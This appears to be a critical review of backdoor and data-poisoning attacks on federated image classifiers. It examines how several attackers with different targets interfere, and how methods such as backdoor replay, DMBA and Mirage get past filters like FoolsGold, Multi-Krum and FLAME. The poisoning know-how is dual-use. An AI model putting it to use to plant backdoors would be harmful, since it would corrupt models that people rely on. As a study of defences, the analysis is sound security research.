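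The same problem can arise when only one client plants a given backdoor. Fung and colleagues planted a backdoor in a digit classifier, using a white pixel in the corner as the trigger and 7 as the target class. With one malicious client, the attack success rate was 0, but accuracy on ordinary images fell below 80% because the model recognised 7s poorly. This was probably because the malicious client and the one honest client with 7s both pushed the model towards answering 7, so FoolsGold penalised them as a pair. FoolsGold can therefore stop a lone attacker, but the model may lose an honest client's data as a result.

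Fung and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data overlapped, from one class per client to random samples of all classes. With five sybils and ten honest clients, the attack success rate stayed below 1% throughout. They argue that the randomness of training keeps honest updates distinct even when the data are similar. However, the attack success rate doesn't measure how much weight the honest clients kept.

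FoolsGold also has practical drawbacks. It needs to recognise returning clients, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients and that the server needs memory for their models. Krum also compares every pair, but it needs no history.

### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that combine clients' updates one parameter at a time, without evaluating any update as a whole. The coordinate-wise median uses the median of the clients' values for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values, then averages the rest.

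*Fall of Empires* gives a small example in which the median fails. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for one parameter, so their mean is 0.1. Two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which moves the parameter in the wrong direction even though an honest client sent that value.

Now suppose the second malicious client is planting a different backdoor that depends on another parameter, and sends an ordinary 0.1 for this one. The median returns to 0.1, and a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end goes from −0.67 to 0.03. The two clients no longer reinforce each other, because only one of them is pushing each parameter. They would do so again if both backdoors needed the same parameter to move in the same direction, which is plausible when they share a target class. If the backdoors needed it to move in opposite directions, the two clients' updates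 would largely cancel.

If the number of malicious clients is fixed, spreading them across backdoors should weaken each backdoor against these rules. But the server limits each parameter separately, so several backdoors don't have to share a single limit, and an attacker can make many small changes that each stay within the honest range. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, under weak assumptions about the honest updates, the worst-case error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with 2.7 million parameters, that is a factor of about 1,600.

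Yin and colleagues assume that all honest machines draw their data from the same distribution. But if only one honest client has images of the digit 1, its values may be outliers on the parameters that matter for recognising 1s, and both the median and the trimmed mean will tend to suppress them. Both rules also fail if there are enough malicious clients. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh stress in their 2020 FoolsGold paper, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, that Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all need a limit on the number of malicious clients.

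### Which predictions have experiments behind them

Experiments support the central claim about FoolsGold, that it catches groups of clients with a shared goal. In the 2018 paper, Fung and colleagues compared it with Multi-Krum on a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding one digit, and up to nine sybils that mislabelled 1 as 7. They gave Multi-Krum the true number of sybils as $f$. Multi-Krum worked up to about 33% sybils and failed beyond that, while FoolsGold still worked with nine. All the sybils had the same goal, so the experiment doesn't show how either filter would respond to a second one.

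The tests of FoolsGold also included several attacks at once, mostly ones that mislabelled classes without a trigger. In one scenario, separate groups of five sybils attacked different classes. (The text describes two groups, but the summary table lists five.) FoolsGold stopped most of the attacks in the study and did worst against lone attackers, but each group in this scenario had five clients with the same goal, which is the pattern FoolsGold looks for. In another test, every sybil mixed data for two attacks, labelling 1s as 7s and 4s as 9s. The average attack success rate never exceeded 0.3%, as expected when all the sybils have the same mixture.

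The most informative test of attackers with different goals used network traffic. Five malicious clients relabelled five different kinds of attack traffic as normal, and FoolsGold stopped them. FoolsGold compares the parameters that determine the model's output, and the clients may have looked alike there because all five attacks had the same target class. The result therefore may not contradict the prediction that clients with different goals escape. It is also unclear whether each attack had only one client, because a later passage refers to "5 sets of sybils". Fung and colleagues did not test the case where FoolsGold should be weakest, in which each backdoor has one client and a different target class.

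The prediction that diversity hurts attackers against Krum, the median and the trimmed mean rests on the scoring rules and small calculations like the ones above. Researchers have also tested three independent attackers against Multi-Krum and FoolsGold, but success there depends on interference and trigger quality as well as on how similar the updates are. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks, found that whether malicious clients share a dataset also greatly changes how well attacks that manipulate updates work and how long they last. Two experiments described as using "three attackers" may therefore differ in more than the number of backdoors.

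Since Krum and FoolsGold have opposite weaknesses, a server could run both. Fung and colleagues tested this against five sybils with a shared goal and one separate attacker that sent the same malicious update every round. Neither filter alone stopped both attacks, but FoolsGold combined with Multi-Krum at $f = 1$ did. Three clients with three different backdoors would be harder to stop. In the ten-update example, Multi-Krum with $f = 1$ would remove one of the three malicious updates, and FoolsGold would give the other two full weight. Setting $f = 3$ would remove all three, but the server would then need to know how many malicious clients to expect, a requirement FoolsGold was meant to remove.

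## How backdoors with different targets weaken one another

Even if a server accepts every malicious update, some of the backdoors may fail, because training the model on one backdoor can interfere with another.

### Why one backdoor can undo another

The last layer of an image classifier shows the mechanism in its simplest form. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. Suppose the model has already learned backdoor A, so an image with trigger A and features $h_A$ gets the target class $a$. Another client now trains on an image with trigger B, features $h_B$ and target class $b$. Write $z_a$ and $z_b$ for the scores of the two classes on the image with trigger A, and $q_a$ and $q_b$ for the probabilities that the model currently gives them on the image with trigger B. With the usual cross-entropy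 loss, one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the last layer's weights changes the lead of $a$ over $b$ by

$$\Delta(z_a - z_b) = -\eta\,(1 + q_a - q_b)\,(h_A \cdot h_B)$$

The middle factor is 2 when the model assigns an image with trigger B to class $a$ with probability 1, and it shrinks to 0 as the probability of $b$ approaches 1. In ResNet-18, the network in many of the experiments below, the final features are never negative, so $h_A \cdot h_B$ can't be negative either. Each step for backdoor B therefore pushes images with trigger A towards B's target class, unless the two images have no features in common. *Infighting in the Dark*, by Li and colleagues, studies independent attackers and also locates the conflict in the model's features.

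If both backdoors have the same target class, the sign reverses and each step for B strengthens A. Similar triggers should therefore be a problem only when their targets differ. If the triggers are identical, the model can give only one answer per image, so the success rates for different targets cannot add up to much more than 100%.

Liu, Man and colleagues tested both kinds of overlap in *Act in Collusion* (2024, revised 2026), using three malicious clients and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The average attack success rate was 95.92% with distinct triggers and targets, and 95.62% when some of the targets overlapped. When the triggers overlapped instead, one backdoor stayed at 95.40% and the other two fell to 0%.

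Honest training also weakens backdoors. If $b$ is the true class of an ordinary image, the same formula describes how an honest client's training moves the model towards classifying the triggered image correctly. A backdoor therefore fades even when it is the only one, and only weakening beyond that counts as interference.

### Eight attackers who do not cooperate

The experiments in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* used up to eight attackers. The triggers were 24-pixel rectangles in the top left corner of the image, ranging from a single row (trigger 1) to a single column (trigger 8). The server used FedAvg and picked ten of 100 clients each round, and the clients' data were non-IID. The attacks began after the shared model had converged. Besides CIFAR-10, the researchers used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs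 in 200 classes).

In the single-shot setting, each attacker submitted one update, scaled up a hundredfold to replace the shared model, and the attackers took turns ten rounds apart. Every backdoor reached nearly 100% in its own round and had almost vanished by the next attacker's turn. Thirty rounds after the last attack, the average success rate was 27.81% on Fashion-MNIST, 3.36% on MNIST and 0.89% on CIFAR-10. (The last two rows of results look swapped, because the clean accuracy given for CIFAR-10 is 96.32% and for MNIST only 77.84%.)

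On Tiny-ImageNet, the last attacker's backdoor scored 99.30% and the other seven scored 0. But clean accuracy was 0.50%, which is chance level with 200 classes. The model was probably classifying nearly every image as the last attacker's target class, with or without a trigger.

It is unclear how much of the loss in this setting came from interference, because a lone attacker's backdoor also faded to almost nothing within 100 rounds on three of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, it dipped and then climbed back to nearly 70%. Model replacement also hurts earlier attackers, because the shared model loses whatever the next attacker's local training erases.

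The effect is clearer in the multiple-shot setting, where the attackers took part in each of 200 rounds and did not scale their updates. The table shows the results for trigger 1 as other attackers joined.

| Number of attackers | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.38% | 96.82% | 61.33% | 93.55% |
| 2 | 86.31% | 96.40% | 45.36% | 89.29% |
| 4 | 88.19% | 99.30% | 41.00% | 77.42% |
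| 6 | 87.53% | 99.18% | 48.69% | 24.55% |
| 8 | 86.53% | 99.40% | 55.87% | 0.01% |

On MNIST, the extra attackers did not weaken trigger 1. On Fashion-MNIST, it lost about ten points when the second attacker joined and little after that. The CIFAR-10 figures are less reliable, since every lone attacker on that dataset scores at least 74.06% elsewhere in the paper. The collapse on Tiny-ImageNet is far too large to be noise. The shared model's clean accuracy also fell there, from 51.54% with one attacker to 38.32% with eight. The researchers suggest that, with 200 classes, the model has too little capacity to learn several backdoors on top of its main task.

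The average success rate across all backdoors can hide interference between them. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 61.33% with one attacker to 80.01% with seven, which the researchers read as a sign of growing vulnerability. Over the same range, trigger 1's success rate fell from 61.33% to 46.60%. The average rose because the attackers who joined later had more effective triggers.

Trigger 8 did worst on three datasets, scoring 41.26% on Fashion-MNIST, 49.30% on MNIST and 27.19% on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that a vertical line is hard for the model to detect, but the model learned trigger 8 well when it was the only backdoor. When they tested each of the eight triggers with a lone attacker on Fashion-MNIST, the average was 99.38%, so no trigger can have scored below about 95%. Shared pixels don't explain the low scores either. Trigger 8 shares at most half its pixels with any other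 trigger, while triggers in the middle of the range share two thirds or more with their neighbours and did much better.

In the semi-multiple-shot setting, the eight attackers took part for 100 rounds and each multiplied its update by 12.5. Their combined scaling equaled the hundredfold scaling of a single-shot attack, so in each round the shared model became roughly the average of eight separately backdoored models. This worked on the two easier datasets, where the backdoors' success rates averaged 90.92% (Fashion-MNIST) and 90.12% (MNIST). On CIFAR-10, two backdoors reached about 36% and the rest were at or near 0, and on Tiny-ImageNet all eight were at 0. The attack also largely ruined the model on these two datasets, where clean accuracy dropped to 19.71% and 13.95%, respectively.

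The study tests clipping and added noise, both in the multiple-shot setting. Neither is an anomaly-based filter. Clipping had almost no effect, probably because the attackers weren't scaling their updates. Adding random noise, as in differential privacy, cut the average backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10 from 76.75% to 56.21%, but clean accuracy also fell from 76.21% to 41.66%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the noise lowered backdoor success rates by only three to five points.

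These experiments compare a backdoor planted by one attacker with the same backdoor planted alongside up to seven others, but they do not include eight attackers who all plant the same backdoor. This gap does not matter much for Tiny-ImageNet, because seven more clients with trigger 1 would presumably have strengthened that backdoor, and the missing comparison would probably show an even larger loss from having different goals. The gap matters more for filters, because most of them assume that attackers are a minority. Eight attackers in every round would supply 80% of the updates if they count towards the ten selected clients, so a filter that failed here could have failed because of the number of attackers alone.

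### Three clients under one adversary

In Liu and colleagues' Distributed Multi-Target Backdoor Attack (DMBA), a single adversary gives each of its clients a different trigger and target class. In the main experiments, three malicious clients attack a converged model in different rounds with scaled-up updates. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes).

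Liu and colleagues began by adapting an existing split-trigger attack, giving each client a white block in a different corner and its own target class. On traffic signs, each new backdoor sharply weakened an earlier one. The cosine similarities between the three clients' last-layer gradients were −0.11, −0.17 and −0.04. Liu and colleagues call this a severe conflict and blame it for the weakening.

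Those numbers look too small to explain a collapse. A cosine of −0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 100 degrees, which is close to perpendicular. If the three updates were equally long, the second and third together would cancel about 28% of the first one's progress in its own direction, which should weaken a backdoor but not destroy it. Overwriting is a more likely cause, as in the single-shot attacks above, because here too each client trains for its own backdoor and then submits a scaled update. However, the similarities cover only the last layer, and the conflict could be worse in other layers.

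DMBA's main remedy is backdoor replay. During local training, each malicious client also sees a few examples of the other clients' backdoors, so its model retains them. With replay, the cosine similarities between the malicious updates turned positive. Liu and colleagues ran the attack with and without replay, keeping the total number of triggered examples the same. Without replay, one backdoor on each dataset scored above 99.9%, while the other two scored between 0 and 7.30%. All three exceeded 91% on every dataset with replay.

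This is the best evidence of interference in the paper, because the triggers and the numbers of clients and backdoors all stay fixed. It also suggests that the earlier failures had little to do with the model's capacity, since the same network could hold three backdoors once each client took the others into account in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' single client, which planted ten trigger sentences at once, is further evidence of this.

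The second part of DMBA is a set of faint triggers that differ in colour channel and pattern fineness, to keep their features apart. Liu and colleagues compared them with three simpler designs in the same attack framework. These also appear to have used replay, since most of their backdoors survived. For each design, the table gives the success rate of the weakest of the three backdoors when its attack stopped, and of the weakest 30 rounds later.

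| Triggers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block at three transparencies | 81.57%, then 28.08% | 93.26%, then 59.39% | 3.37%, then 51.18% |
| Pixel patterns in different colour channels | 88.63%, then 60.98% | 23.65%, then 19.77% | 65.72%, then 86.47% |
| Triangles in different places | 92.83%, then 87.09% | 99.04%, then 93.24% | 89.31%, then 84.63% |
| DMBA | 93.97%, then 73.12% | 80.42%, then 67.76% | 91.76%, then 78.07% |

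DMBA kept every backdoor above 80% at the end of its attack, as Liu and colleagues claim. But the triangles lasted better, and after 30 rounds their weakest backdoor was ahead of DMBA's weakest on all three datasets. DMBA's advantage is that its triggers are harder to see, not that its backdoors coexist better.

Some of these figures need caution. The text gives DMBA an average success rate above 92% across the datasets and above 83% after 30 rounds, but the CIFAR-100 averages are 87.76% and 74.54%. The CIFAR-100 results for the colour-channel patterns, including the 23.65%, also appear elsewhere in the paper as DMBA's own results with a fainter trigger, so one set is probably a copying error. The traffic-sign backdoor rose from 3.37% to 89.92% thirty rounds later, so the other backdoors had suppressed it without erasing it, and a test that ended with the attack would have missed its recovery.

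DMBA also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 72% without an attack to 53.74%. A server operator with even a small test set would notice the drop, but might not guess the cause.

The average success rate stayed around 90% or higher with up to nine malicious clients, each with its own backdoor. It fell to about 80% with 12 and 15 clients, where clean accuracy also dropped substantially, and both collapsed with 18. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to limited capacity and growing conflict between the backdoors. However, the number of clients sending scaled updates rose with the number of backdoors, so 18 such clients might have ruined the model even if they had all shared one backdoor.

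### What replay does to a filter's chances

Liu and colleagues tested DMBA on CIFAR-10 against three defences. ClippedClustering adapts a clipping limit to the updates and sorts them into clusters, which is meant to handle non-IID data better. SignGuard filters updates by the signs of their entries, which show whether each parameter goes up or down. An attacker can scale its update without changing those signs. DP-FedAvg, a differentially private form of federated averaging, adds noise when the server combines the updates.

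All three defences weakened some backdoors, but none consistently suppressed all three, and several backdoors kept fairly high success rates after the attack ended. Liu and colleagues show these results only as training curves and give no acceptance rates, so it is unclear whether ClippedClustering and SignGuard accepted all the malicious updates, or removed some and the rest still planted the backdoors. They conclude that robustness against one backdoor does not necessarily carry over to several, but the experiment can't establish this because it has no run in which three clients plant a single backdoor against the same defences.

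Their similarity measurements show that replay makes malicious clients more alike, which should help these clients against Krum and hurt them against filters that split clients into two clusters. They also argue that replay makes malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones, but the measurements don't support this because they compare malicious clients only with one another.

The measurements are especially relevant to FoolsGold because it also compares clients on the last layer. Without replay, the similarities between malicious clients were all below zero, far below the roughly 0.38 at which FoolsGold starts to reduce a client's weight. If their accumulated updates were equally dissimilar, and no honest client closely resembled them, all three malicious clients would get full weight. Replay raises the similarities, but whether it raises them enough for FoolsGold to detect is unknown.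 Liu and colleagues describe FoolsGold but did not test it.

The adversary therefore faces a trade-off that does not arise with a single backdoor. Training the clients separately helps them evade FoolsGold but also makes them overwrite one another's backdoors.

### A trigger for every class

Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, went further and created a trigger for every class at once, ten in total on CIFAR-10. Each trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. The malicious clients jointly fit it to the features that the shared model already associates with the target class. They add it only to training images of that class, which keep their correct labels. Because no client trains the model to label a dog as a ship, the contradictory training signals described at the start of this section largely disappear. All the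 malicious clients also share the full set of triggers, as they do with replay.

Hao and colleagues made 30 of 100 clients malicious in their standard setup. When they varied this share from 1% to 50% on CIFAR-10, success rates differed considerably between classes. The best trigger, for class 9, came close to 95%, and most triggers stopped improving once around 30% of clients were malicious. They also report a 77.39% success rate for a "zero-shot attack", which relies on transferring the triggers. If the target model had never trained on the triggers, as the name suggests, that figure measures how well they fool an ordinary model and is weak evidence about planted backdoors. The main results are open to the same doubt, because a pattern fitted to what a model has already learned about a class may work to some extent without any poisoning.

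Hao and colleagues also claim that their attack bypasses defences that catch attacks with visible patches. But their attack differs from those in its trigger, labels and number of target classes, so the comparison doesn't show that having ten backdoors helped. Varying the share of malicious clients while keeping ten triggers does isolate the effect of the number of attackers.

None of the three studies includes the reverse experiment, which would keep the malicious clients the same and change only the number of backdoors. *SoK*, the 2026 review of distributed attacks, describes such comparisons as rare. Nguyen and colleagues came closer in their tests of FLAME by holding the total at 40 malicious clients, but each added backdoor left fewer clients for the others.

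## Three independent attackers tested against six defences

Most of the interference experiments above ran without a filter. Li and colleagues added filters in the final version of *Infighting in the Dark*, which appeared in June 2025 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They tested six attacks against six defences on three image datasets, each time with three attackers who had different target classes and did not cooperate. One of the attacks is their own, Mirage, which they called M2M in an early draft.

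### The attackers and their turns

In these experiments, the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round to train a ResNet-18, and the clients' data are non-IID. The model trains without attacks until round 2,000, and the attackers then have 100 rounds. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the GTSRB traffic signs.

Attackers can send updates only when the server selects them, so the three rarely take part in the same round. If each attacker is a single client, as the description implies, about 73% of rounds contain no attacker, 25% contain one, and fewer than 3% contain two or more, which amounts to only two or three rounds in the whole attack. The pigeonhole argument against fixed clusters applies only when a round contains several kinds of malicious update, so this experiment barely tests it. It mainly tests whether backdoors from different rounds can survive in the same model,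 and whether a filter can block attackers that appear one at a time.

Four of the six attacks use fixed triggers. Vanilla is plain training on triggered images. PGD (projected gradient descent) also keeps the malicious model within a set distance of the shared one. Neurotoxin changes only parameters that honest training rarely touches, so that the backdoor lasts longer. Chameleon also aims for durability, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues say it achieves this through contrastive learning, a method that teaches a model which examples to treat as similar. Each attacker uses the same trigger in all four attacks, according to Li and colleagues, so any difference between these attacks comes from how the attacker trains.

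A3FL and Mirage instead fit the trigger to the current shared model. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) looked for triggers that would keep working even if the server discovered them and trained the model to ignore them. It assumed a single adversary, and when the server picked several malicious clients in one round, they all used the same trigger. On CIFAR-10, in a similar setup with 100 clients, a single malicious client reached 99.75% against a server that clipped updates. The best of four rival attacks, including Neurotoxin, reached 13.9%. So A3FL was already far ahead of fixed triggers with only one backdoor in the model.

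### Why ordinary backdoors push one another out

Li and colleagues started with two Vanilla attackers in one model and found that when one attacker's success rate rose, the other's fell. They then compared the features the model computed for the two sets of triggered images. The two sets of features overlapped with each other, and both lay outside the regions that normal images occupy.

When an image with trigger A and an image with trigger B have nearly the same features, $h_A \approx h_B$, the last layer has almost no basis for giving them different classes. If two attackers have different targets, at most one can then succeed, whichever has more influence on the model at that moment. This is an extreme case of the interference formula in the previous section, where the damage grows with $h_A \cdot h_B$. The conflict also appeared when three attackers each used a different method (Vanilla,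 Chameleon and Neurotoxin).

Mirage avoids the overlap by making triggered images resemble the target class in the model's features. An attacker whose target is "ship" adjusts its trigger until the model processes a dog image with the trigger much as it processes an ordinary ship image. The model already separates ships from trucks, so attackers with different targets don't interfere with one another, even without coordinating. Li and colleagues call this an in-distribution mapping because the triggered images lie where normal data already do.

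The A3FL results support the diagnosis but show that this remedy isn't the only one. Without a defence, three A3FL attackers on CIFAR-10 averaged 99.52%, and the best and worst were only 0.23 points apart. Li and colleagues' plots show A3FL's triggered images in tight clusters with clear boundaries, which they interpret as a stronger mapping outside the normal data. Backdoors can apparently coexist if they are far enough apart, whether or not they resemble normal images. The abstract's claim that earlier attacks are ineffective with several targets is therefore too strong.

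### What an average over three attackers hides

Li and colleagues report the mean success rate of the three attackers at the end of training. If one attacker reaches 95% and the other two fail completely, the mean is 31.7%, the same as if all three reached 31.7%. The paper therefore also gives the gap between the highest and lowest success rates, which is 95 points in the first case and zero in the second.

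Together, the two numbers nearly determine the individual results. Let $m$ be the mean, $g$ the gap and $h$ the highest of the three rates. The middle attacker must lie somewhere between the best and the worst. If it ties with the best, $h = m + g/3$, and if it ties with the worst, $h = m + 2g/3$. So

$$m + \frac{g}{3} \;\le\; h \;\le\; m + \frac{2g}{3}$$

and the range is often narrower because no rate can fall below 0 or exceed 100%. Vanilla on CIFAR-10 without a defence has a mean of 31.88% and a gap of 87.68 points. One attacker must therefore have reached 88% to 90%, while the other two stayed below 8%. A mean of about a third with a large gap is the usual sign of one winner and two losers. The winner is probably often the attacker that the server happened to pick last, since the success rates swing back and forth during the attack and the table records only the end.

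### Results on CIFAR-10

Each cell gives the mean attack success rate in per cent, followed by the gap in percentage points.

| Defence | Vanilla | PGD | Neurotoxin | Chameleon | A3FL | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.88 (87.68) | 31.25 (92.78) | 52.99 (90.29) | 39.65 (79.98) | 99.52 (0.23) | 99.54 (0.27) |
| DeepSight | 31.71 (88.29) | 31.08 (92.63) | 39.24 (83.50) | 36.66 (79.66) | 96.56 (7.74) | 97.39 (3.82) |
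| FoolsGold | 32.50 (89.50) | 31.67 (93.96) | 80.91 (21.83) | 45.46 (67.25) | 95.30 (12.02) | 97.35 (2.51) |
| RFLBAT | 30.55 (88.34) | 33.27 (99.79) | 33.27 (73.12) | 37.15 (86.42) | 87.83 (10.21) | 97.29 (2.11) |
| BackdoorIndicator | 28.76 (85.32) | 20.60 (59.50) | 29.98 (60.32) | 8.21 (5.13) | 70.33 (88.45) | 93.46 (3.90) |
| FLAME | 1.83 (5.26) | 3.39 (9.90) | 40.97 (94.04) | 1.38 (3.71) | 79.40 (60.23) | 95.90 (2.42) |
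| Multi-Krum | 1.59 (4.56) | 1.18 (3.25) | 1.89 (5.18) | 1.90 (5.25) | 78.15 (64.41) | 92.30 (3.12) |

Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates with the closest neighbours, did best against fixed triggers. It held each of those four attacks to an average success rate below 2%, and the most successful attacker reached about 5%. This fits the Krum scores in the earlier examples, because no other update carries the same backdoor to lower a lone malicious update's score. Multi-Krum was much less effective against A3FL. The mean of 78.15% and the gap of 64.41 points imply that two attackers reached about 99% or more and the third about 35%.

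FLAME kept Vanilla, PGD and Chameleon below 4%, but one Neurotoxin attacker reached at least 94%, the second between 17% and 29%, and the third less than 6%. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because Neurotoxin averaged only 0.27% against FLAME on CIFAR-100 and 5.15% on traffic signs, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. FLAME did about as well as Multi-Krum against A3FL, holding one attacker to about 40% while the other two reached nearly 100%.

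DeepSight, which inspects the submitted models for signs of what the clients trained on, had little effect on most of the attacks. FoolsGold also had little effect on Vanilla or PGD. This would be expected because FoolsGold penalises clients that resemble one another, and these attackers have different goals.

Neurotoxin's mean rose from 52.99% with no defence to 80.91% with FoolsGold, and the gap implies that all three attackers exceeded 66%. So three fixed triggers with different targets can sometimes coexist, which the overlap diagnosis does not predict. FoolsGold may have helped the attackers by reducing the weight of honest clients that looked alike. On the other two datasets, though, one Neurotoxin attacker again succeeded and the other two failed.

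RFLBAT, the filter that compresses updates before clustering them, reduced clean accuracy by three to six points and did little against fixed triggers. In one of the RFLBAT cells, Li and colleagues mark at least one Neurotoxin attacker as having passed 90%, but given the mean and gap in that cell, no attacker could have exceeded about 82%. The mean is identical to the one for PGD in the same row, so it may be a copying error.

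Mirage had the highest mean in every row. Its lowest mean on CIFAR-10 was 92.30%, against Multi-Krum, and the gap was small enough that each of the three backdoors must have exceeded 90%.

### Where the other datasets differ

RFLBAT did much better on CIFAR-100, where it held Vanilla, PGD and Neurotoxin below 1% and Chameleon to 18.01%, but clean accuracy fell from about 70% to between 61% and 63%. On traffic signs, it again failed against all four fixed-trigger attacks, with means between 33% and 57%. Multi-Krum was more consistent. It held the fixed-trigger attacks below 0.4% on CIFAR-100 and below 5% on traffic signs, with almost no loss of accuracy.

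Mirage's lead over A3FL depends heavily on the dataset. Against Multi-Krum, it was 14 points on CIFAR-10 but about two on CIFAR-100 and less than one on traffic signs. FLAME reduced A3FL's mean by about 20 points on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100, but barely changed it on traffic signs. Mirage had a large lead on every dataset only against BackdoorIndicator.

When Li and colleagues continued training without a defence for 900 rounds after the attack, Mirage and A3FL were still above 90%, while the fixed-trigger backdoors faded quickly. Zhang and colleagues tested A3FL with a single backdoor and five malicious clients against a server that clipped updates. A3FL was still above 80% after 1,000 further rounds, so its durability doesn't depend on having several backdoors either.

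### When a defence stops one attacker out of three

BackdoorIndicator looks for backdoors that rely on inputs unlike the normal data. Mirage should therefore evade it, while A3FL should be easier to catch because its triggered images stay outside the normal data. Li and colleagues report that the defence detected at least one of the three A3FL attackers, but that the others still planted their backdoors.

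| A3FL against BackdoorIndicator | Mean | Weakest attacker | Middle attacker | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.33% | about 11% | over 99% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.13% | 0–6% | 6–19% | 93–99% |
| Traffic signs | 85.05% | 68–75% | 80–93% | 93–100% |

With BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10, the three backdoors worked 70.33% of the time on average. This average combines one backdoor that almost completely failed with two that worked nearly every time, so anyone using the model would still face two working backdoors. On CIFAR-100, only one attacker succeeded. On traffic signs, even the weakest backdoor worked more than two thirds of the time, so it is doubtful that the defence stopped anyone there.

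Li and colleagues explain the misses by arguing that BackdoorIndicator works only when an attacker's backdoor is similar to the mapping the defence builds for its test. They say fixed triggers tend to meet this condition and A3FL's adaptive triggers often don't. That may be part of the explanation, but fixed triggers got past BackdoorIndicator too. The best Vanilla attacker reached about 85% on CIFAR-10 and more than 91% on traffic signs.

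Chance could also have affected the results. An attacker who controls one client can expect to take part in ten of 100 rounds, but there is roughly a one-in-six chance that at least one of three attackers takes part in five or fewer. A backdoor might therefore be weak because the server rejected the attacker's updates or because the attacker rarely took part. Acceptance rates for each attacker would distinguish these cases, but Li and colleagues report only success rates, so they infer detection from a backdoor's failure.

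Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell with BackdoorIndicator, from about 92% without a defence to 85–86% in the runs with the other five attacks, but it was 91.10% in the run with Mirage. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the defence rejected fewer updates overall in the Mirage run, that could explain both the higher accuracy and the successful attack.

### Better triggers or more backdoors

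Every experiment in the main comparison has three attackers with three backdoors, so the number of backdoors can't account for differences between attacks. Trigger design accounts for much more of the difference than training method does. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, the four fixed-trigger attacks, which use the same triggers but different training methods, average between 31% and 53%. A3FL and Mirage, which adapt their triggers, both average more than 99%.

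In a separate test, Li and colleagues varied the number of Mirage attackers from one to five, each with its own target. The table shows the first attacker's success rate as others joined.

| Number of attackers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.06% | 99.82% | 99.73% |
| 2 | 99.39% | 99.66% | 99.82% |
| 3 | 99.01% | 99.47% | 99.79% |
| 4 | 98.71% | 99.91% | 99.86% |
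| 5 | 98.66% | 99.79% | 99.98% |

The first backdoor's success rate hardly dropped, and no attacker's rate fell below 97% in any of these runs. This is good evidence that Mirage backdoors barely interfere with one another, at least up to five. However, Li and colleagues name no defence for this test. The server probably ran no filter, because the three-attacker means on CIFAR-100 and traffic signs exactly match the undefended results in the main comparison. The test therefore can't show whether a filter that stops one Mirage attacker would fail against five.

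The default Mirage trigger is a faint pattern blended into the image. Li and colleagues also tried small square patches, all in the top left corner, and the three attackers still averaged between 94% and 97% on each dataset. So the attackers do not need to put their triggers in different places.

The experiments don't test the same three clients with a single shared trigger and target class against the same filters. The closest substitute is a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, which includes all six defences on CIFAR-10 and also uses ResNet-18 and ten of 100 clients per round. But ten of their clients are malicious, all share one backdoor, and the attack lasts 300 rounds. The table lists their results beside the three-attacker means, with Vanilla as the fixed-trigger attack.

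| Defence | Fixed trigger, one backdoor | Fixed triggers, three backdoors | A3FL, one backdoor | A3FL, three backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 31.88% | 96.9% | 99.52% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 31.71% | 96.9% | 96.56% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 32.50% | 100.0% | 95.30% |
| RFLBAT | 39.0% | 30.55% | 93.8% | 87.83% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 28.76% | 17.2% | 70.33% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 1.83% | 99.6% | 79.40% |
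| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 1.59% | 60.5% | 78.15% |

A3FL defeated most of these defences with a single backdoor. With three, its success was higher in some rows and lower in others. For fixed triggers, mean success was lower with three backdoors in every row, partly because the average hides the one attacker in three that usually reached about 90%. FLAME is a clear exception, because it stopped all three Vanilla attackers but not the single shared backdoor. The number of malicious clients could be one reason, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

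BackdoorIndicator may have held A3FL to 17.2% with one backdoor by rejecting nearly every client's update, rather than by detecting the malicious ones accurately. Dao and colleagues found that it flagged 93.5% of the malicious updates, but only 12.9% of the updates it flagged were malicious. With ten malicious clients among 100, a filter that rejected every update in the rounds they measured would have raised that second figure to about 15%. A3FL's rise to 70.33% with several backdoors may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that several backdoors are harder to stop.

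Dao and colleagues also found an error in A3FL's official code, which lets triggered images take values outside the valid range. When they fixed the error, the attack became much less effective. Li and colleagues write that they followed the original implementations, so their A3FL results may be too high.

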